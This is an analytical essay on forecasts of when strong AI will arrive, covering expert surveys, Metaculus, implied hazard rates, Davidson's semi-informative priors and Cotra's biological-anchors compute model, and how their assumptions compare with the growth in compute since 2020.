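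The dates forecast in the AI Impacts surveys don't track growth in compute. Between 2016 and 2022, the compute used to train notable models grew at least 4,000-fold at the rates Epoch AI has estimated, and the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved by two years. From 2022 to 2023, that date moved by 12 or 13 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports a 48-year shift in the date when AI could do every occupation. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, and surprise at what AI could already do explains the jump better than another year of growth in compute.

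The date for every task moved earlier all three times. Consistent forecasters can be surprised in the same direction three times running, but a respondent who expected the next survey to show an earlier date again should have given that earlier date at once. We can't tell from the surveys whether anyone made this mistake, because each had different respondents. There were 352 in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

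AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the recent progress. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a response rate of 10% and adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. The answers also conflict. An AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the respondents' forecast for occupations is 56 years later than their forecast for tasks. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) attributes this gap to the wording of the questions, and warns that people who chose to work in AI may be too optimistic about it.

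The median forecast on Metaculus has moved both later and earlier. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) stored in February 2025 has a median of April 2030. By late October the median was June 2033. The same date also appeared on the page of Anthony's (2020) "weakly general" question. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows little change by the following February, but the median then moved two and a half years earlier before the autumn.

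These forecasts also allow a direct test of how belief about one fixed date changes. In the early-2025 copy, Metaculus forecasters together gave more than a 75% chance to a general AI system by 2040. They gave between 50% and 75% in October 2025 and more than 75% again in autumn 2026, while compute grew throughout. Some of the movement may come from a change in who was forecasting, since the number of participants rose from about 1,500 to 1,900.

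Forecasts for the "weakly general" system changed more. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than Metaculus forecasters had expected in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026, and the latest median is September 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute has followed the same people over time, which avoids the problem of changing samples. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants ended within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved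 up by more than one point and 11% moved down by more than one point. These revisions are small given how quickly AI improved over those nine months, as one would expect if the participants had already predicted much of the improvement.

The AI Futures Project, a group that builds forecasting models, also revised its dates only a little in its August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), moving them slightly earlier. The dates are for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is much narrower than strong AI. The group said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

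Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them believed AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. The sample is too small and informal to reveal much about the profession, but the results show how much the answer depends on the definition.

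### The hazards these forecasts imply

A forecast with two or more dates implies an average hazard between them, meaning the yearly chance that AI arrives if it hasn't already. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, the forecast was a 10% chance of AI that can do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The chance that it has not arrived falls from 90% to 50% over those 20 years, which is an average hazard of about 2.9% a year.

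The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI first need adjusting, because they assume that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree in time. If it does, the experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the experts' overall 50% date is nearer 2057 than the headline 2050.

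Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which gives one person's view, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and puts its probability at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecast | Implied hazard per year, in order of time |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | about 3% to 2027; 3% to 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | 1.7% to 2039; 2.6% to 2050; 2.7% to 2065 |
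| Astral Codex Ten | 5.6% from 2027 to 2034; 6.1% to 2045 |
| Metaculus, first general AI (autumn 2026) | 18% to March 2028; 14% to November 2030; 11% to October 2036 |

None of these comes close to a hazard that doubles every year. If the hazard started at 1% and doubled every year, the cumulative probability would rise from about a quarter to about three-quarters in two years. The Metaculus forecasters spread the same rise over eight and a half years, and their implied hazard falls with time.

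The figures are only rough averages. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each AI Impacts respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then used judgement both to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. Three points per person are too few to show much about how the hazard changes from year to year.

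A forecast hazard can also be flat or falling because the forecaster is uncertain about the true hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 20% a year or 1% a year. Their forecast hazard for the first year is the average, 10.5%. Ten years without strong AI would be much more likely if the true hazard were 1%, so after such a decade the forecaster would think there was only about an 11% chance that it was 20%. Their forecast hazard would have fallen to 3%, even though the true hazard was constant. Similarly, someone could be certain that the hazard will double every year once research passes some point, and still forecast a nearly flat hazard because they don't know, to within decades, when that point will come.

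## Research effort counted as a series of trials

A forecaster who can't tell whether the yearly hazard is 20% or 1% should lean towards 1% as years pass without strong AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applies this reasoning to a range of possible hazards. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only yearly figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. He estimates that this person should give AGI about an 8% chance of being built by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a person doing the same work.

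Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each a unit of research input that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, which the forecaster has to estimate from the failures so far.

### Laplace's rule and its optimism

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that, before any observations, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If an event has failed to happen in all of n trials, his rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. This is the share of successes after adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, to the n real ones.

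Most histories date AI research from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020, 64 years of trying had failed, so Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance in 2021. The chance that all 16 years to the end of 2036 fail is

**65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%**

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Davidson thinks this is far too high. Before any research had taken place, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those early figures also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. If a trial lasts a month, the chance within ten years is 99%, and if it lasts two years, 83%. By 2020 the length hardly matters, and monthly trials also give about a 20% chance by 2036. But the excessively high starting probability still inflates that figure. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Laplace's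 rule doesn't take this into account.

### A formula for the next m trials

Davidson replaces the fixed 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, the first-trial probability p. A second number, the virtual successes v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to p as failures accumulate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

**1 / (1/p + n/v)**

The number of virtual successes determines how much fifty failures lower an initial estimate of 1/100. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, and with 0.1, it falls to 1/600. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 too large, because fifty failures in a row are unsurprising if the true chance is 1/100. He thinks that with ten virtual successes the estimate responds too little, since it would still be 1/110 after a hundred failures. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly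 uses 1.

With one virtual success the arithmetic becomes simple. Let a = 1/p + n. The next trial fails with a chance of (a − 1)/a, the one after it with a chance of a/(a + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, almost everything cancels, and the chance that all of the next m trials fail is (a − 1)/(a + m − 1). Therefore

**chance of success within m more trials = m / (a + m − 1)**

At the end of 2021, for example, 65 yearly trials had failed and 15 remained before the end of 2036. If p is 1/300, then a is 365, and the chance of success in those 15 trials is 15/379, or about 4%. Davidson counted from the end of 2020, with 64 failures and 16 trials remaining, and got 4.2%.

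### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of past cases. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was openly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because lists like this leave out failures, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of work, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate of 50% within fifty years implies about 1/50.

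The other three groups suggest limits or rough values:

- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If ten of them would transform society, and fewer than one in twenty will arrive within a decade, p should be below about 1/100.
- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two in history, which suggests a p below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson thought this group had the best data and the least relevance.

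He settled on a range for p of 1/1,000 to 1/100. With yearly trials, that range gives a probability of 1.5% to 8.9% for 2036, so the result depends more on p than on anything else in the calculation.

The starting date, before which failures are little evidence about later chances, matters much less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as a human brain became affordable to a large project, raises the 4.2% only to 4.8%. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial, because it could be argued that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, would cut the figure to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that period, so Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress. All the years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the result for 2036 is about 3%.

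Sixty-four years of failure also reduce the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 64 years. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for decades and failed" does not justify a figure far below 5%. A forecaster who gives such a low figure must have expected AGI to be extremely hard before anyone began.

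### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% rise in the compute used for the largest training run so far.

To count trials in researcher-years, he first needed to know how much growth was built into his yearly figure. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. He then set the chance per trial so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. AI research had grown faster, at about 11% a year judging by published papers, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 ordinary years,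 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. In the formula, a is now 460, and the chance by 2036 is 40/499, or 8%.

Davidson needed a way to convert growth in compute into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The compute needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years probably doubled once. Davidson's central assumption was that five doublings of training compute are equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years, so each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 ordinary years.

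The compute used in the largest training run doubled about 59 times from one dollar's worth in 1956 to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Those doublings count as about 193 ordinary years of failure. Davidson expected the price of compute to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest run. These scenarios add 37 or 69 ordinary years, and give a 7% or 12% probability of strong AI by 2036. His central figure for compute is higher, at 15%, because he averaged this method with others based on estimates of the computation performed by brains and evolution. Some of those methods count failures only from shortly before 2020, so they include very few.

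| A trial is | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| a 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| a 1% rise in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

*Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as Davidson estimated it in 2021.*

To combine them, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from versions in which AGI would probably have arrived by 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He gets his lowest overall estimate for 2036, 1%, by setting p to 1/1,000 and ignoring compute. He gets his highest, 18%, by setting p to 1/100, assuming $100 billion of spending and putting most of the weight on a late start.

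If forecasters allow that AGI may be impossible, greater optimism at the start can lead to greater pessimism now. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1/10 chance (p) that it would arrive in the first year. After 64 years without AGI, the chance that it is impossible would have risen to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 6%. With a p of 1/300, the chance of impossibility would have risen only to 23%. Davidson took this effect as a reason to avoid high values of p.

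### The unit decides the shape of the curve

The odds of success within m more trials are m to (a − 1), so they grow in direct proportion to the number of trials. Whether the chance of strong AI rises exponentially therefore depends on how many trials take place each year.

If each 1% rise in the input counts as one trial, a doubling contains about 70 trials, because 1.01^70 is about 2. An input that doubles every year therefore adds about 70 trials each year. The odds grow only linearly while the input grows exponentially, and the probability rises more and more slowly.

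If a trial is one researcher-year, the yearly number of trials is proportional to the number of researchers. If the workforce doubles every year, the odds therefore grow exponentially in the long run. The table compares the two cases, both with a = 1,000 and 70 trials in the first year.

| Years | Trials so far, if each is a 1% rise | Chance of success | Trials so far, if each is a researcher-year | Chance of success |
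|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 6.5% | 70 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 210 | 17% | 490 | 33% |
| 5 | 350 | 26% | 2,170 | 68% |
| 10 | 700 | 41% | 71,610 | 98.6% |
| 20 | 1,400 | 58% | 73 million | over 99.99% |

The hazard also differs. With 1% trials, it starts at 6.5% a year and falls to 4% after ten years of failure, because the number of trials per year stays the same while the estimated chance per trial drops. With researcher-years, it nearly doubles at first, from 6.5% to 11.6%, then levels off near 50%. By then, each year's work roughly equals all the work before it, and failures lower the estimated chance per trial about as fast as the number of trials grows. The hazard could keep doubling only if the forecaster were so sure of the chance per researcher-year that no number of failures would change the estimate.

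If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in research, steady exponential growth in research produces the same number of trials every year, so it doesn't make the chance of strong AI grow exponentially. The number of trials per year would rise only if the growth rate of research rose.

### Davidson's reasons for the percentage unit

Davidson prefers percentage steps mainly because he doesn't know how much effort AGI requires, even to within a factor of a thousand. They spread the chance of success across many orders of magnitude of effort, whereas counting single researcher-years concentrates it in the few decades when total effort passes the assumed level of difficulty. Counting researcher-years might therefore make AGI much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, and he thought nobody could have justified such a prediction in 1956.

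This is a good argument for Davidson's isolated forecaster, but it is weaker for anyone with evidence about how much effort or compute AGI needs. Davidson grants that his model is a poor fit for a forecaster who has an end point in mind. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ calculations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the model puts more than half the probability below 10²³, near the start of the range. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude instead. Each failure then raises the chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed, because fewer increases remain.

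Davidson's second argument uses Jones's equation. If ideas get harder to find at all (β above 0), each 1% rise in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% when β is 0.5. He then assumes that every 1% rise in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, so each 1% rise in total research can count as one trial.

But this result depends mainly on that last assumption. If β were 1, as the central estimates for AI research imply, technology would rise in proportion to total research. Each researcher-year would then count equally if equal absolute gains in technology, rather than equal percentage gains, were equally likely to produce AGI. Jones's equation is compatible with either assumption. The ECI gives some support to using percentage gains, since scores have risen by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.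 Even so, equal steps on an index needn't be equally likely to end in strong AI. If human level lies at a particular point on the scale, the steps near that point matter far more than the rest.

Davidson also objects to the forecasts that result from counting single researcher-years as trials after a very long run of failures. If research grew 11% a year for a thousand years without producing AGI, a forecaster using that unit would still put the chance of AGI in the next year near 10%. That does seem wrong, but such growth is impossible, since it would multiply the number of researchers by about 10⁴⁵. The case is therefore a weak guide to the next twenty years, for which the two units also give very different answers.

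The percentage unit is a sensible default for someone who knows almost nothing about how difficult the task is. The slow rise in the probability reflects that ignorance and is not evidence that research becomes less effective.

### Objections and replies

Some readers reject the starting point, arguing that AI research had no clear first trial and that a year of work in 1956 had no real chance of producing AGI, let alone the same chance as a year of work today. Researchers build on earlier results, whereas each trial in the model has the same chance of success regardless of the trials before it.

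Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, and tested how much it matters. He built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own trials, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. In these versions, the chance of success is almost zero in the early years and rises later. The probability of AGI by 2036 increases from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. He also notes that a forecaster can drop the trials and treat the model as a belief about how long AGI takes, such as a 50% chance of more than 300 years of effort and a 20% chance of more than 1,200.

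The first of these replies works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. In another test, Davidson gave each achievement a 50% chance in its first year, as Laplace would, and supposed that some were still missing in 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is missing and 0.8% if three independent ones are. The number of achievements still missing can therefore affect the forecast more than the whole history of failure does.

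The choice of comparison cases is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the model, warns that the result depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, p, which comes from a subjective selection of cases. (The guide gives p as 4%, but that is the model's resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would point to a much lower p. The method may also count the early failures twice, because anyone who picks p today knows about them and may choose a low number for that reason before the formula lowers it again.

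Davidson calls all four of his comparisons fairly weak, and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. In response to the alchemy example, he says that experts think AGI is possible in principle and that a large field is working on it. His wide final range is a fair response to the rest of the criticism, but it means the 8% mostly reflects his judgement. The judgements are also spread over a very long text. The economist Robin Hanson (2020) reviewed a draft in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, where he contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers dig for them. Davidson did publish an online tool that lets readers enter their own numbers.

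Another objection is that the model ignores what AI systems can do. A year in which AI learns to write software counts the same as a year without progress. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, so that a forecaster could start from his figure and adjust it. He expected the state of AI in 2021, which was far from human level, to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, and expert surveys to raise it over the following decades. The approach is most useful when evidence about progress is poor. As an example of strong evidence, Davidson gives forecasting the release of the next iPhone after Apple has announced the date.

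### The 2021 estimate five years on

Davidson calculated that another five years without AGI, up to 2025, would lower his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. No system met his definition of AGI by the end of 2025.

But the 4.6% relies on his 2021 forecasts of the inputs, and compute has grown much faster than his lower forecast, in which the largest training run grows roughly 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. If the largest run has grown 4.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for notable models, it passed that 2,200-fold increase after about five years. At Davidson's central exchange rate, this growth adds 36 ordinary years of failure to the formula by the end of 2025. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 13% if compute keeps growing at that pace, and about 6% if it only doubles each year. With calendar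 years as trials, the chance is 2.9%. Faster growth in compute has therefore roughly offset the extra failures, and the model's estimate is still between a few per cent and the low teens.

Current forecasts that draw on what AI can do are much higher than Davidson's 4.6%. In autumn 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a general AI system about a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. Their definition differs from Davidson's, but as a rough comparison, moving from 4.6% to 75% multiplies the odds by about 60. To justify that change, recent progress would have to be about 60 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were more cautious, giving a 20% chance by 2039, which is about five times Davidson's odds with three more years allowed. These forecasters disagree mainly about how to interpret the achievements of AI systems, which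 Davidson's model leaves out.

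## Computing power as a threshold to be crossed

Davidson's trials suit a forecaster who has no idea how much research strong AI takes. Many forecasters think they have some idea, and they express it in computing power. They assume that strong AI requires a certain amount of effective compute, and that developers will build it fairly soon after they can afford that amount. Because nobody knows the amount, the forecaster divides the probability among many possible thresholds. Then

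**chance that strong AI is within reach = share of the probability at or below the compute available**

As effective compute grows, it passes more of the possible thresholds, and the chance rises.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Suppose a forecaster is sure that strong AI requires more effective compute than anyone has used so far, but no more than a trillion (10¹²) times as much. That range spans twelve factors of ten. If the forecaster considers them equally likely, each has an 8.3% chance of containing the threshold. Compute that grows fivefold a year covers 0.7 of a factor of ten annually, so the probability that it has crossed the threshold rises by about 5.8 percentage points a year. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the probability rises by about 1.2 points a year. In both cases the probability grows linearly, reaching 100% after about 17 years at the faster rate and 82 at the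 slower one.

A forecaster who thinks some levels are more likely than others might use a bell curve instead. The table compares the even spread with a bell curve that has the same midpoint and a standard deviation of two factors of ten.

| Years | Even spread, compute grows 5× a year | Bell curve, 5× | Even spread, 1.4× | Bell curve, 1.4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
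| 6 | 35% | 18% | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 52% | 56% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 70% | 88% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 87% | 99% | 18% | 2.8% |

The bell curve makes the chance follow an S-curve over time. With fivefold growth, the chance rises by only 0.3 percentage points in the first year and by about 14 a year in the middle. For the first four years it grows much as the exponential claim predicts, at least doubling every year, from 0.1% to 5%. But the yearly multiple shrinks from the start, and the doubling stops long before the chance is high.

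The chance would rise exponentially all the way only if the forecaster considered every number of calculations up to the maximum equally likely to be the threshold, instead of every factor of ten. The chance would then be proportional to compute. But if compute grew fivefold each year, 80% of the probability would fall in the final year before the maximum, so the forecaster would be claiming to know the threshold almost exactly.

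If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the chance that it has been crossed rises in a straight line. But the chance of crossing it in a given year, if it hasn't been crossed already, rises from 5.8% in the first year to about 12% halfway through the range.

### Estimates from the brain

The earliest thresholds came from comparing computers with brains. Moravec compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images, and scaled the result to about 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, set an upper bound of roughly 10¹⁷ by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. Bostrom thought the true figure might be much lower, since many neurons seem to repeat the same signal.

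The fastest supercomputer of late 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² calculations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would pass Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. He also made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would have worked out the principles needed for the software by about 2012.

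He also used the threshold to explain why AI had disappointed people. For decades, researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper, so they kept working with about a million calculations a second, comparable to the power of an insect's brain. On this view, their failure was not evidence that AI would also fail on better machines.

The hardware forecast was accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2005, and Bostrom added a postscript noting that the machine had passed Moravec's figure without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Computers have almost certainly passed the upper bound of 10¹⁷ too. Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI. At 10¹⁷ a second, the training would have taken more than nine months.

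A computer as powerful as a brain is therefore not enough to produce a strong AI, though it might be enough to run one. Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind and left out the computing needed to create it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, moved the threshold from the computing needed to run an AI to the computing needed to train one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how many calculations it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model could fall short of strong AI at some tasks.

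Her lowest estimate comes from a human lifetime. She assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ over the first 32 years of life. She then raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. Her highest estimate covers all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nematode worm's brain performing 10⁴ calculations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ calculations.

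Between these lie three estimates for a neural network that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second of experience. They use the formula

**training compute = calculations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points**

The middle term is the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to determine whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to plan a career. Cotra considered anything from one second to 32 years plausible, and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. For a medium horizon of about nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds), her median of 3 × 10³⁴ implies roughly 10¹⁴ data points.

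The genome estimate assumes long horizons but far fewer data points, because models with fewer adjustable parameters need less data. Its model has only about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
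| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (9 hours to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default, but thought developers could probably find ways to shorten it. For instance, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, and its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

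She gave a 90% probability that the amount of calculation evolution performed, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used fewer calculations in all its training than all animal brains perform in one second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. AlphaStar's greater ability is a good reason to treat the evolution estimate as a rough ceiling, though StarCraft gives clear and frequent feedback that many other kinds of work don't. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, also gives weight to these higher levels and argues that developers will probably reach some of them this century, which would strongly suggest that transformative AI is feasible.

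Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each level. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that efficiency would double every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run could rise to 1% of the richest country's national income. These assumptions gave a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability rises by an average of 2 points a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.6 points a year afterwards, slowing as it would on the upper half of an S-curve.

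Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for transformative AI, come to think short-horizon training more promising, and seen faster progress than she expected. These figures imply a hazard of 4.4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6.4% from 2036 to 2040 and 2.2% from 2040 to 2050. One commenter on the update thought the final drop too steep, because nobody can be confident about exactly when growth in compute will level off.

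### One wrong growth rate

Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that John Crox compared her assumptions, and Davidson's later version of the model, with Epoch AI's figures. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox puts the growth at 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in efficiency.

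Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of efficiency, which she expected to rise only about 1.3-fold a year. She relied mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of the model than on any other.

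Cotra's medium-horizon median is 11.5 factors of ten above GPT-3's roughly 10²³ calculations. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes about 21 years, and at 10.7-fold growth it takes 11. This correction to the growth rate matters more than most disputes about the anchors. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

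Davidson's version, which lets AI speed up research, had a median of 2043, which becomes 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. That is close to many current forecasts, but matching them doesn't make it a successful prediction, and the forecasters have seen the same growth in compute.

In Cotra's model, dates this early had less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn, who re-ran it with faster efficiency gains and a lower compute requirement, thought its forecast was overconfident because it used single values for highly uncertain growth rates. A forecaster who is unsure of both the threshold and the speed of approach should give a wider range of dates than one who is unsure of only one of them.

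### The levels already passed

In 2022, PaLM's training used more than 10²⁴ calculations, the raw figure for a human lifetime. Cotra's adjusted thresholds are harder to check because they assume 2020 methods. They should be compared with effective compute, which accounts for efficiency gains since then, and estimates of those gains differ widely. If physical compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training run in 2026 uses about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. The table converts that figure into its 2020 equivalent.

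| Yearly gain in efficiency | Largest run in 2026, in 2020 terms | Anchors whose median lies below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 10²⁷ | none |
| 3-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | lifetime |
| 10-fold | 2 × 10³² | lifetime, short horizon |

Nobody can therefore say with confidence how many of the anchors AI has passed. Passing them would also change the forecast only modestly. In 2020 Cotra had already removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon one, because companies would have trained a transformative model by then if so little computing power were enough. Ruling out both anchors completely would now raise the weight on the medium horizon from 30% to 40%, and the weight on "more than any of these" from 10% to 13%.

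Cotra's thresholds allow researchers two to five years to work out how to use the compute, so it is too early to conclude that a level AI reached in 2025 is insufficient.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because today's systems can do most tasks that take people seconds but are not AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes the experience a model learns from and doesn't limit the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If a system that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do an hour's work, this is some evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than she expected.

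### If software is the limit

A compute threshold is a useful guide only if compute is what developers lack. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg explained in a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that the argument's weak step is the one from hardware to software.

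He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Faster machines had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger gains. The missing ideas might be rare and have to come in sequence, with each experiment depending on the results of the last. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

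Once computers are powerful enough, extra hardware does little for the chance of success. Suppose the missing idea has a 2% chance of turning up each year. The chance within ten years is 18%, whether compute grows a thousandfold or stays the same. More compute can still help by making experiments cheaper. If every tenfold increase raised the yearly chance by a tenth, thousandfold growth over the ten years would gradually lift it from 2% to 2.7%, and the ten-year chance would rise only to about 21%.

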